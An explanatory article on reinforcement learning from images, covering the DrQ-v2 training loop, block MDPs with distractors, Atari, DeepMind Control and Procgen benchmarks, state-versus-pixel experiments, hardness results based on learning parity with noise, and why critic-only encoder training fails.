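# Why reinforcement learning from pixels is hard, and when its methods can be compared

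## How an agent learns to act from images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. At each step the agent chooses an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. In the easiest version of the problem, the agent also receives the state vector, a list of the environment's true variables, such as the angles and speeds of a simulated robot's joints.

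Outside a simulator, there is usually no list of the state variables an agent needs. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which it is nearly impossible to write down the position and velocity of every road edge, highway marker and vehicle that matters. Cameras are cheap, so the agent gets images instead and has to learn what to extract from them while it is still learning how to act.

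### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

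Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, describe a simulated runner that makes this concrete. The cheetah is a flat body on two legs. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, which drive the joints. The state vector that the agent normally receives has 17 entries, eight positions and nine velocities. The reward depends only on the forward velocity $v$, in metres per second:

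$$r(v)=\max(0,\ \min(v/10,\ 1))$$

A cheetah that stands still earns 0 per step, one running at 5 m/s earns 0.5, and anything from 10 m/s upwards earns 1.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much.

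A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Two value functions measure how good a policy is. The state value is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$, and the action value is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi[G_t\mid s_t=s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi[G_t\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a]$$

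An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy would have little left to learn, since it could simply pick the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. It has to estimate them, and a recursion known as the Bellman equation makes that practical:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent does next. The agent can therefore learn from single steps, without waiting for a run to end.

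### One training step, from pixels to weights

When learning from pixels, the agent receives camera images of the cheetah instead of the 17 numbers. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) presents DrQ-v2, an algorithm for this case with a training loop short enough to follow from end to end. DrQ-v2 is also fairly typical. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls DrQ-v2's network design the de facto standard in the field, but argues that it makes training unstable.

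The agent receives the last three frames, each 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 63,504 numbers instead of 17. It needs more than one frame because a still picture shows where the legs are but not how fast they are moving. Strictly speaking, this makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Frame stacking works around this by treating the last few images as if they were the state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) mentions the main alternative, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step.

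The encoder $f$, a convolutional network, turns the stack $x_t$ into a short vector $h_t=f(x_t)$, called the representation. This vector has 50 entries in an earlier agent from *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The rest of the agent receives only the representation, so it can't use any information the encoder drops.

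A second network, the actor, maps $h_t$ to an action. DrQ-v2 adds random noise to that action, more early in training than late, so that the agent also tries actions its current policy would not choose. The simulator moves the cheetah and returns a reward and a new image. Before updating any weights, the agent saves the transition $(x_t,a_t,r_t,x_{t+1})$ in its replay buffer, a large store of past experience.

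Learning happens on old experience. The agent draws 256 transitions at random from the buffer, shifts each image by up to four pixels in a random direction (a form of data augmentation), and runs the images through the encoder as it now stands. A third network, the critic $Q_\theta$, estimates the action value of each stored action. The agent compares that estimate with a target built from the Bellman equation:

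$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}(h_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

$$L(\theta,f)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(h_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer and $a_{t+1}$ is the action the current actor would take at the next step, with a little noise added. The target $y_t$ is bootstrapped, which means that part of it is the critic's own estimate. Suppose the cheetah earned a reward of 0.5, the critic's estimate of the next step's value is 20, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is then $0.5+19.8=20.3$, of which only the 0.5 came from the environment. If the critic's estimate for the present step was 18, the error is 2.3 and the loss is 5.29.

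Training would be unstable if the target were computed with the critic's current weights, so the target uses $\bar\theta$, a slow copy that moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current weights after each update: $\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\bar\theta+\tau\theta$. DrQ-v2 keeps no slow copy of the encoder, so a change to the encoder also shifts the target. The full algorithm also sums the rewards of several steps before adding the critic's estimate, and it trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the base of many other pixel agents, has nearly the same loss but adds a bonus to the target for keeping the policy random.

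Backpropagation then carries the error from the critic's output back through the critic and into the encoder, and the agent adjusts the weights of both slightly to reduce the loss. Next, the agent updates the actor so that the actions it proposes score higher with the critic. The agent doesn't pass the actor's gradient to the encoder, because the actor and critic share the encoder, and changing it would also alter the critic used to judge the actor. Blocking this gradient improved results considerably in the 2019 experiments of Yarats and colleagues. The encoder in this kind of agent therefore learns only from the critic's loss, unless the designer adds an auxiliary objective, which is an extra loss that shapes the representation.

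Agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as joystick moves, do not need an actor. The deep Q-network (DQN), on which most Atari agents are based, computes a value for every action, usually takes the action with the highest value, and uses $\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(h_{t+1},a')$ in the target. How often an agent updates from its stored experience is a separate choice. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, note that DQN makes one update every four environment steps, whereas their own agents make two updates per step.

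### A robot in front of a video

Suppose we replace the plain backdrop behind the cheetah with a film of a busy street. The physics, the reward and the best way to run stay the same, but most of the pixels now change at every step for reasons unrelated to the legs. The film is a distractor, meaning image content that neither affects the reward nor helps the agent choose good actions.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the block MDP, which theorists use to define precisely what an encoder should do. The environment has a hidden state $z$ that the agent never observes. Instead, the agent receives an image $x$ drawn from a distribution $q(x\mid z)$. Many different images can come from the same state, but each image can come from only one. The images therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and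 a perfect decoder from images to states must exist, though the agent is not given it. A general POMDP does not guarantee that such a decoder exists.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, split the hidden state in two, $z=(s,\xi)$. Here $s$ is the endogenous state, the part that the agent can influence, and $\xi$ is the exogenous state, which goes its own way. Their illustration is someone walking beside a pond in a park: $s$ is the walker's position on the path, and $\xi$ covers the ducks, the ripples and the changing light. The result is an exogenous block MDP, and its defining property is that the transition probabilities factorise:

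$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(\xi'\mid\xi)$$

For the filmed cheetah, $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the physics engine, which computes new joint angles and velocities from the current ones and the six action numbers. The street scene has no effect on this calculation. The factor $p(\xi'\mid\xi)$ is the video player. In one of the test settings of *StarWM* (2026), a method for learning world models (models of how an environment changes) under distraction, each simulator step advances the background clip by one frame, whatever the robot does. In another, each step shows a random frame of the same clip, so the frames are out of order but still independent of the actions. In the version of the model used in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$.

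Luo and colleagues define an oracle encoder $\phi^*$ that recovers the task-relevant state from the image, $\phi^*(x)=s$. It gives two images of the cheetah the same representation when the pose and speed match, even if one has a bus in the background and the other a tree, and different representations when the poses differ, even if the background is identical. A body with 1,000 distinguishable states in front of a 500-frame film produces 500,000 hidden states, but the agent needs to tell apart only 1,000. Efroni and colleagues proved that an agent can benefit from this reduction, using an exploration algorithm for which the amount of data needed grows with the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones. Their proof requires that the endogenous state respond to actions almost deterministically.

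The model is an idealisation that fits the cheetah imperfectly. Efroni and colleagues assume a finite number of endogenous states, but the cheetah's joint angles vary continuously. A single frame does not show velocity, so $x$ has to mean the whole stack. The factorisation would fail if the camera turned with the robot, because the robot's actions would then move the background. The distractor also has to stay behind the body. *CF-JEPA* (2026), another world-model method based on the exogenous block MDP, copes with background motion but, according to its description, cannot handle an object that blocks the view of the task.

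### Atari, the DeepMind Control Suite and Procgen

Most of the evidence about pixel-based agents comes from three collections of test environments.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement learning problems. The agent receives the game screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and controls a joystick with 18 possible actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that most agents hold each action for four or five frames and stack several frames to detect motion. They also train on discounted rewards, although their final score is the undiscounted sum. The original console had no randomness, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The 2017 paper therefore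 recommends "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one.

Early Atari agents trained for tens or hundreds of millions of steps. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) cut the interaction budget, the number of environment steps an agent may take before it is scored, to 100,000. At four frames per step, that is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. This variant, Atari 100K, covers 26 games, and researchers rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets 0.5. A common summary is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores across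 games and repeated runs, which keeps a few very easy games from dominating. By that measure, Feigenbaum and colleagues report 0.84 for BBF, an agent with a large network, and 0.96 for a group of five such networks that pool their value estimates.

The DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the cheetah, contains simulated bodies ranging from a single pendulum to humanoids, one with 21 joints and a more detailed one with 56. The agent controls them with continuous numbers instead of a joystick. By default it receives the state vector, but a small piece of software can replace this with rendered images, so researchers can run the same task both ways. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every score is between 0 and 1,000. A cheetah that held 5 m/s throughout would score 500. Agents often repeat actions here too. DrQ-v2 holds each action for two steps, so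 it makes 500 decisions per episode, but Yarats and colleagues count all 1,000 steps against the budget.

Procgen tests whether an agent can cope with situations it has not met in training, which the other two largely leave out. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 games in which a program generates the layout and artwork of each level. The agent receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, without stacking, and has 15 actions. To measure generalisation, Cobbe and colleagues train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, or in the easy mode on 200 levels for 25 million, and then test on the full range of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the easy version but tests only on levels outside the training set. The score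 is the normalised return, $(R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, where $R$ is the return and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed for each game. Agents overfitted heavily to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels before their test scores matched their training scores.

Tomar and colleagues argue that averaging scores across one of these suites hides important differences in how methods perform. In their experiments, the ranking of the methods changed from one kind of task to another, even within the same suite. They attribute these changes to differences in how often the environment gives informative rewards, how far ahead the agent must plan, and whether the image contains distractors.

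Why is it so much harder to learn from 63,504 pixel values than from 17 state variables, when the pictures show the same body doing the same thing? How strong is the evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the test environment in the way Tomar and colleagues describe? And what would researchers have to hold fixed before they could say that one method is better than another?

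## The same task with state vectors and with pixels

The most direct way to measure how much harder pixels make learning is to train the same agent twice on the same task, once with the state vector and once with images. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) introduces Pharos, a software library for this purpose. It contains four families of games. In simple grid the agent walks to a goal cell, and in frozen lake it must also avoid holes. These worlds have fewer than 100 states. Freeway (crossing a road between moving cars) and breakout (knocking out bricks with a ball) are simplified versions of the Atari games, and their larger variants have millions of states. In every game the agent can receive either a vector that describes the state completely or a plain picture in which dots stand for the agent, the cars or the bricks. The transitions,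 rewards and actions are the same either way.

Conserva and colleagues trained DQN on both versions. They changed only the front end of the network, using convolutional layers for pictures and fully connected layers for vectors. Training lasted 50,000 steps in the small worlds and 600,000 in the large ones, with five random seeds per setting. They varied the size of the grids, the number of cars and the width of the paddle, and ran each variant without randomness, with random actions mixed in, and with sticky actions. They then repeated everything with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer. These are the returns for one variant of each game, without added randomness:

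| Game | DQN, vector | DQN, images | PPO, vector | PPO, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid, 4 by 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Freeway, 20 cars, lane length 5 | −4.82 | −0.75 | −0.01 | −0.80 |
| Breakout, 12 by 10 | 34.43 | 49.84 | 3.50 | 11.89 |

In the small worlds, DQN sometimes performed very poorly from images. On frozen lake, its return from images never exceeded 0.01, whatever the size of the lake. On the 4 by 4 grid it scored 0.10, although the image has only 16 cells to tell apart, and the score varied so little between runs that they had probably all settled on the same poor route. But Conserva and colleagues list every grid size twice under the same label, and in the other version DQN did as well from images as from vectors. The two versions probably differ in their penalty cells.

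The order reversed in the large games, where DQN scored higher with images in 51 of the 60 freeway and breakout settings. Conserva and colleagues suggest, but could not test, that neural networks are biased toward smooth functions and perform poorly on long vectors that resemble rows of a table. In breakout, the vector must record which bricks are left. A fully connected network has to learn separately what each entry means, whereas a convolutional filter that detects a brick in one place detects it everywhere.

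Images are not consistently better for large games, though. With PPO, vectors gave the higher return in 23 of the 30 freeway settings. Conserva and colleagues argue that their findings don't depend on the agent, because the performance of PPO and DQN has a correlation of 0.81. But two agents that score high in the same games can correlate that well even if images help or hurt them in different places. The hyperparameters were also tuned for each family of games, not for each kind of input, so part of any gap between vectors and images may come from settings that suited one of them better.

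### Hardness measures that leave out the observation

Pharos aimed to find out whether existing theory can predict how hard a task will be. The best-developed theory covers tabular reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each pair of state and action, so learning about one pair gives it no direct information about another. The difficulty of such a problem comes from having to reach all the states and to distinguish good actions from slightly worse ones.

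The diameter measures how hard it is to reach states. It is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, for an agent that takes the quickest route:

$$D=\max_{s,s'}\ \min_\pi\ T^{\pi}_{s\to s'}$$

Here $T^{\pi}_{s\to s'}$ is the expected number of steps from $s$ to $s'$ under policy $\pi$. On an open 4 by 4 grid where the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, opposite corners are six moves apart, so $D=6$.

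Suboptimality gaps measure how hard it is to tell actions apart. The gap of an action is the return that the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$$

The hardness measure is the sum of $1/\Delta(s,a)$ over the suboptimal actions. An action that lowers the expected return by 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, while one that lowers it by 0.01 adds 100. Smaller differences count for more because an agent needs far more data to detect them.

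Neither formula includes the observation, so both measures give the same number for the grid as a vector and as a picture, even when DQN scores 1.00 on one and 0.10 on the other. Conserva and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting linear models to DQN's cumulative regret, the total return it lost during training compared with an optimal policy. The inputs were the diameter, the gaps, the effective horizon (a measure of how far ahead an agent has to look), and markers for the family of games and the type of observation.

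A single model for all the results explained about 9% of the variance in regret, partly because it had only one coefficient for the effect of images. Images hurt DQN in the grids and helped it in the large games, so no single coefficient could fit both. Separate models for each type of observation show that the tabular measures do help explain the regret of deep agents, though less so with images. The measures explained 60% of the variance with vectors and 30% with images, and with images none of the coefficients was statistically significant.

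Models for single families generally fitted better, explaining 96% of the variance for frozen lake, 92% for breakout, 67% for freeway and 42% for simple grid. In freeway, the type of observation was the only significant predictor. The frozen lake model may be unreliable, because if each setting contributes one averaged result, it has five coefficients fitted to only twelve data points. It also showed no significant effect of observation type, although DQN's returns in that game were between 0.71 and 0.98 with vectors and almost zero with images. These results are hard to reconcile, though the vector agent may have learned late, and regret counts every early failure.

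### Continuous control from a camera

Pharos images are small and clean. In robotics, pixels seem to hurt performance more consistently, though there is less evidence. In *ReDOA*, Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026) trained SAC in simulation to turn a box upright against a pedestal with two robot arms. One agent received state variables such as joint positions and the pose of the box, and the other received images. The state-based agent reached a high return early. The image-based agent improved more slowly and ended with a lower return.

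Training with images also took longer in wall-clock time. Training for 15 million steps took 12 hours with state vectors and 26 hours with images, or roughly 350 and 160 steps per second. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute this to rendering, because the simulator has to draw an image at every step. Rendering time is separate from the difficulty of learning, and a comparison that counts only environment steps leaves it out. The learning curves cover a single task, so they can't show how the gap varies from task to task.

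The image probably contained everything the agent needed. Kajitsuka and colleagues also ran state-based policies on a real robot, with printed markers on the box to track its pose. They recorded 45 episodes, painted the markers out of the images, and trained a new policy to imitate the recorded actions from one camera and the joint angles. Without any markers, this policy succeeded in 70% of trials. So a camera shows enough to do the task fairly well, at least on the real robot, and a network can learn to use that information when it is given the right actions. The image-based SAC agent had to discover those actions while it was still learning to interpret the images.

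One remedy is to train a network to recover the state vector from images, then give its output to a policy that already works on states. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, tried this on Cartpole, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their state-based policy scored 915 with the true state. They then trained a state estimator by supervised learning on 100,000 samples from the image version. With the estimated state, the same policy scored 189, about the same as a random policy, which scored 192.

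Byrd and colleagues compared this with a recurrent policy that receives only its past actions and the rewards that followed, not the state. This policy scored 836 with true rewards and 735 when a network estimated the rewards from images, using the same 100,000 samples.

Byrd and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the target, since the reward is one number and the Cartpole state is five. I doubt this explains all of the difference. A single frame shows the angle of the pole, which the reward mostly depends on, but not the velocities, which make up two of the five state numbers. The reward-based policy also has a memory, so it can infer motion from several steps and smooth over a bad estimate. The state-based policy had learned from exact states, so it was not trained to handle errors.

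 The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

The result also depends on a dense reward. Byrd and colleagues note that a reward given only at the goal would leave a reward-based policy without useful input for most of an episode. Even a dense reward carries less of what the policy needs as the state grows. On a task where the agent moves a point towards a target, reward-based policies reached 99% of the maximum reward in one dimension but only 57% in six, while state-based policies stayed above 99%. Still, on Cartpole, recovering the full state was clearly the harder route to good actions, even with a correct label for every image, which an ordinary pixel-based agent doesn't have.

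### Why good prediction may not be enough

Even if an agent could learn to predict any sensible label from images, which is the supervised part of the problem, the rest would not be easy in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved this in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, given certain assumptions from cryptography.

Their setting is the block MDP, with an unknown decoder $\phi^*$ from each image $x$ to its hidden state. The supervised task is regression. The learner receives independent pairs of an image and a label $y$ between 0 and 1, where the average label depends only on the hidden state:

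$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=f(\phi^*(x))$$

It has to predict that average for new images with a small squared error. Earlier work had shown that finding a good policy in a block MDP is at least as hard as making these predictions, and Golowich and colleagues asked whether it is harder.

An agent faces two difficulties that the regression learner doesn't. It has no labels for the hidden states, so it is unclear what it should predict apart from the rewards. Its data also depend on its own behaviour, so if it never changes its policy, it may never visit most of the environment.

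The main theorem concerns reward-free exploration, in which the agent must find a set of policies that together reach every part of the environment that can be reached. For any constant $C$, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than accurate regression by a factor of at least

$$(H A S\log|\Phi|)^C$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $A$ the number of actions, $S$ the number of hidden states and $\Phi$ the set of possible decoders. With $H=10$, $A=4$, $S=20$ and $\log|\Phi|=50$, the bracket equals 40,000, and $C=2$ makes the factor 1.6 billion. The obstacle is computing time, not data. The number of episodes an agent needs grows only polynomially with $\log|\Phi|$ and the size of the hidden MDP, but known algorithms that need so few episodes may have to search through the decoders themselves, and there are exponentially many of those.

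A companion result covers agents that do receive rewards. Golowich and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy in every block MDP, even with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that solves the regression problem instantly. This proof uses a different assumption, that pseudorandom permutations exist. These are scrambling functions that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

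### The assumption after autumn 2026

The main theorem rests on the hardness of Learning Parities with Noise (LPN). Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, define the problem as follows. There is a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits. The solver receives random strings $a$, each with one further bit

$$b=\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod 2$$

where $e$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and 0 otherwise, and must recover $s$. If $s=101$ and $a=111$, the two strings share two 1s, an even number, so $b$ is 0 unless noise flips it. Without noise the solver only has to solve a system of linear equations. With noise, the errors accumulate as it combines equations.

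Golowich and colleagues assume that when the noise level is $1/2-\delta$, the time needed to solve learning parity with noise (LPN) grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, 49% of the bits are wrong. They construct block MDPs in which regression is no harder than LPN with low noise, but anyone with a fast exploration algorithm could use it to solve LPN with high noise.

Assumptions of this kind had a bad autumn. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables $n$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

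$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

This is only slightly faster than exponential, and many hardness results survive with a marginally weaker bound.

LPN did not depend on ETH. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a central open question whether LPN's hardness can follow from any worst-case assumption. The new algorithms don't provide an obvious attack either. At constant noise rates, the best known LPN algorithm already takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, a bigger saving than the one for 3-SAT. Translating LPN into 3-SAT would also add variables for the noisy samples, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) observes that an encoding with $n\log n$ variables is already too large for the new algorithms to run in subexponential time.

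The closest results were on Learning with Errors (LWE), a relative of LPN that uses integers modulo $q$ instead of bits. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack on some forms of LWE from the ETH refutation, but explicitly does not claim that the attack is practical. Anthropic also found a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, which belongs to the same area, but NPR reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Learning theorists still rely on LWE. For example, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses it to prove new lower bounds. None of these attacks applies to LPN, so the assumption behind the exploration theorem still stands, though it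 remains an unproved conjecture.

If the theorem's assumption holds, better image prediction cannot by itself guarantee efficient exploration in every block MDP. A designer who wants a guarantee has to assume something more about the environment. Golowich and colleagues note that several natural special cases do reduce to regression.

The theorem doesn't show that the cheetah or the box is such a hard case. Its environments hide their states much as a cipher hides a message, and there is no reason to think that a rendered robot does the same. The theorem also doesn't predict how many extra steps an agent needs when images replace the state vector. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this sort of mismatch, noting that training neural networks is also intractable according to standard theory, yet practitioners do it every day. They therefore compared exploration with regression instead of proving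 that exploration is hard in absolute terms. The slow image-based learning in Kajitsuka and colleagues' simulation, where a dense reward guided the arms towards the box, needs a more ordinary explanation.

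## Why rewards alone train an image encoder poorly

An agent without an auxiliary objective trains its encoder only through the critic's loss. This can work poorly even with clean images and a dense reward. In 2019 Yarats and colleagues trained SAC on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using either state vectors or images. After 3,000 episodes, SAC scored 836 on the cheetah task from state vectors and 366 from images. On walker walk, where a two-legged body has to walk forwards, the scores were 974 and 33. The gap was smallest on cartpole swing-up, where SAC scored 860 and 758.

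They also tested the encoder directly by freezing the encoders of two trained cheetah agents and fitting a linear map from each representation to the true joint positions and velocities. The map worked well for the encoder that had also learned by reconstruction, where a decoder redraws the image from the representation. It worked much less well for the encoder that had learned from reward alone, which held over 90% of its agent's weights.

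### One number per transition

The critic's loss reaches the encoder's weights $\phi$ through the chain rule. For a single transition, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}=2\,\big(Q_\theta(h_t,a_t)-y_t\big)\;\frac{\partial Q_\theta}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \phi}$$

The bracketed term is the critic's error, a single number, and the reward enters the gradient only there. The next factor has one entry for each of the 50 or so numbers in the representation and depends on the critic's current weights, which are random at the start of training. The encoder, which has 63,504 inputs, therefore gets only one number per transition that carries information from the environment. At first, an untrained critic determines how that number changes the representation.

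Supervised image classification uses the same chain rule, but the error is more useful. With ten classes, the error has ten entries and comes from a label someone has checked. A single number per image can also be enough to train a network. For example, a network can learn to estimate a person's age from a photograph because the ages are accurate and depend on what is in the picture. Rewards are often less informative. The cheetah earns 0 whether it is standing, lying on its back or sliding backwards, and the critic has to predict a sum over hundreds of future steps from one stack of frames.

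The signal gets even weaker when the critic has other inputs besides images. Robots can usually measure their own joint angles, so designers feed these to the critic too. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained critics on successful demonstrations of robot-arm tasks and found that the arm's position alone predicted progress. The critic could fit its targets mostly from the joint angles, which left little error for the encoder to learn from. Hung and colleagues added a loss that trains the critic to rank good actions above others, which requires information about where the objects are. Across 18 simulated tasks, encoders pretrained this way needed about half as much interaction as randomly initialised ones.

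### Targets that start out wrong

The error in the bracket is useful only if the target $y_t$ is accurate, and early in training the target is mostly noise. A cheetah that moves at random earns about 0.01 per step. Suppose the slow copy of the critic outputs 0.3 for the next image. The target is then $0.01+0.99\times0.3=0.307$, and 97% of it comes from the random initial weights. For a nearly identical image, the copy might output −0.2, which gives a target of −0.188. The loss then pushes the encoder to separate two images that don't differ in any way that matters.

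The slow copy makes these targets change gradually, but it doesn't make them right. Accurate information enters only through the rewards and spreads back to earlier states over many updates. Unlike a classifier's labels, which stay fixed throughout training, the targets keep changing because both the critic and the policy it evaluates change.

### Data the agent gathers itself

A classifier also trains on a fixed set of images that doesn't depend on its predictions. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, point out that an agent's data are strongly correlated and vary a great deal, since the agent collects them while it learns. Sampling randomly from the replay buffer breaks up runs of near-identical frames, but it can't supply situations that no earlier policy reached. If the cheetah spends its first episodes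 on its back, the encoder's early training images mostly show it upside down.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately exaggerated this effect by making 100,000 updates on the first 2,000 transitions before training continued normally. Agents without data augmentation learned far more slowly afterwards, while those with it were largely unaffected.

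Correlated data can't be the whole problem, however, because the encoder can also fail on a fixed dataset.

### A critic that fits its own errors

Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, collected 15,000 transitions from a simulated cheetah acting at random and gathered no more data. They trained a critic and its encoder on this set to convergence, then trained an actor to choose the actions the critic rated highest. Since the data never changed, any difference between agents had to come from how the critic learned.

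| Input to the critic | Final critic loss | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Images, randomly shifted | 0.021 | 86.5 |
| Images, not shifted | 0.0021 | 9.2 |
| State vector | 0.012 | 79.1 |
| Images, encoder frozen at random weights | 0.023 | 43.6 |
| Images, encoder frozen after training with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 |

The agent trained on unshifted images had the lowest loss but the worst return. An agent whose encoder was frozen at random weights got a return almost five times as high, so in this setting, training the encoder on the critic's loss was worse than not training it at all.

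Cetin and colleagues traced the failure to the critic's targets. Without shifts, the critic's estimates correlated almost perfectly with its own targets from the start of training, but much less with the returns the cheetah actually earned. The critic had learned to reproduce its own random initial outputs, which Cetin and colleagues call catastrophic self-overfitting. In classification, an overfitted model has memorised correct labels and fails on new images, so the term is slightly misleading for a critic that had memorised wrong values.

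The convolutional layers make this possible. To fit arbitrary differences between similar images, the encoder has to respond to fine detail, and the representations in the unshifted agent were on average 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Its feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces, were jagged where the other agent's were smooth. The gradients arriving at those maps were jagged too. Cetin and colleagues measured this with a normalised discontinuity score,

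$$\mathrm{ND}(z)=\frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,i,j}\frac{D(z)_{cij}}{z_{cij}^2}$$

where $z$ is a stack of $C$ maps of height $H$ and width $W$, and $D$ is the expected squared change from one position to its neighbours. Applied to the gradients, a high score went together with poor performance. Averaging the gradients over time hardly lowered the score, so the jaggedness was not sampling noise that later batches would cancel. Random shifts help because they spread each gradient over neighbouring positions.

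Larger reward signals also helped. Rescaling the rewards raised the unshifted agent's return to 38.6, and summing ten steps of reward before adding the critic's estimate raised it to 36.5. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the failure requires three conditions together: the critic's loss is the only objective, the encoder is convolutional and unregularised, and rewards are small or rare at first.

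These returns are tiny on a scale that runs to 1,000, and the offline test covers one task. The test is a good model of early training but provides little evidence about later stages. Cetin and colleagues also trained DrQ-v2 online. When they switched off the shifts after 500,000 steps, performance, if anything, improved slightly. By then the targets apparently contained enough real reward to train on.

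### Why SAC-AE blocks the actor's gradient

The actor has a loss of its own, and it might seem wasteful not to use it. But SAC-AE, the agent that Yarats and colleagues built in 2019 by adding reconstruction to SAC, keeps it away from the encoder, as DrQ-v2 does. In SAC the actor minimises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid h)-Q(h,a)\big],\qquad h=f(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for random behaviour. The loss falls when $Q(h,a)$ rises. One way to raise it is to choose a better action $a$. But if the gradient also reaches the encoder, another way is to change $h$ so that the critic outputs a higher value for the same action. The loss then improves although the cheetah runs no faster.

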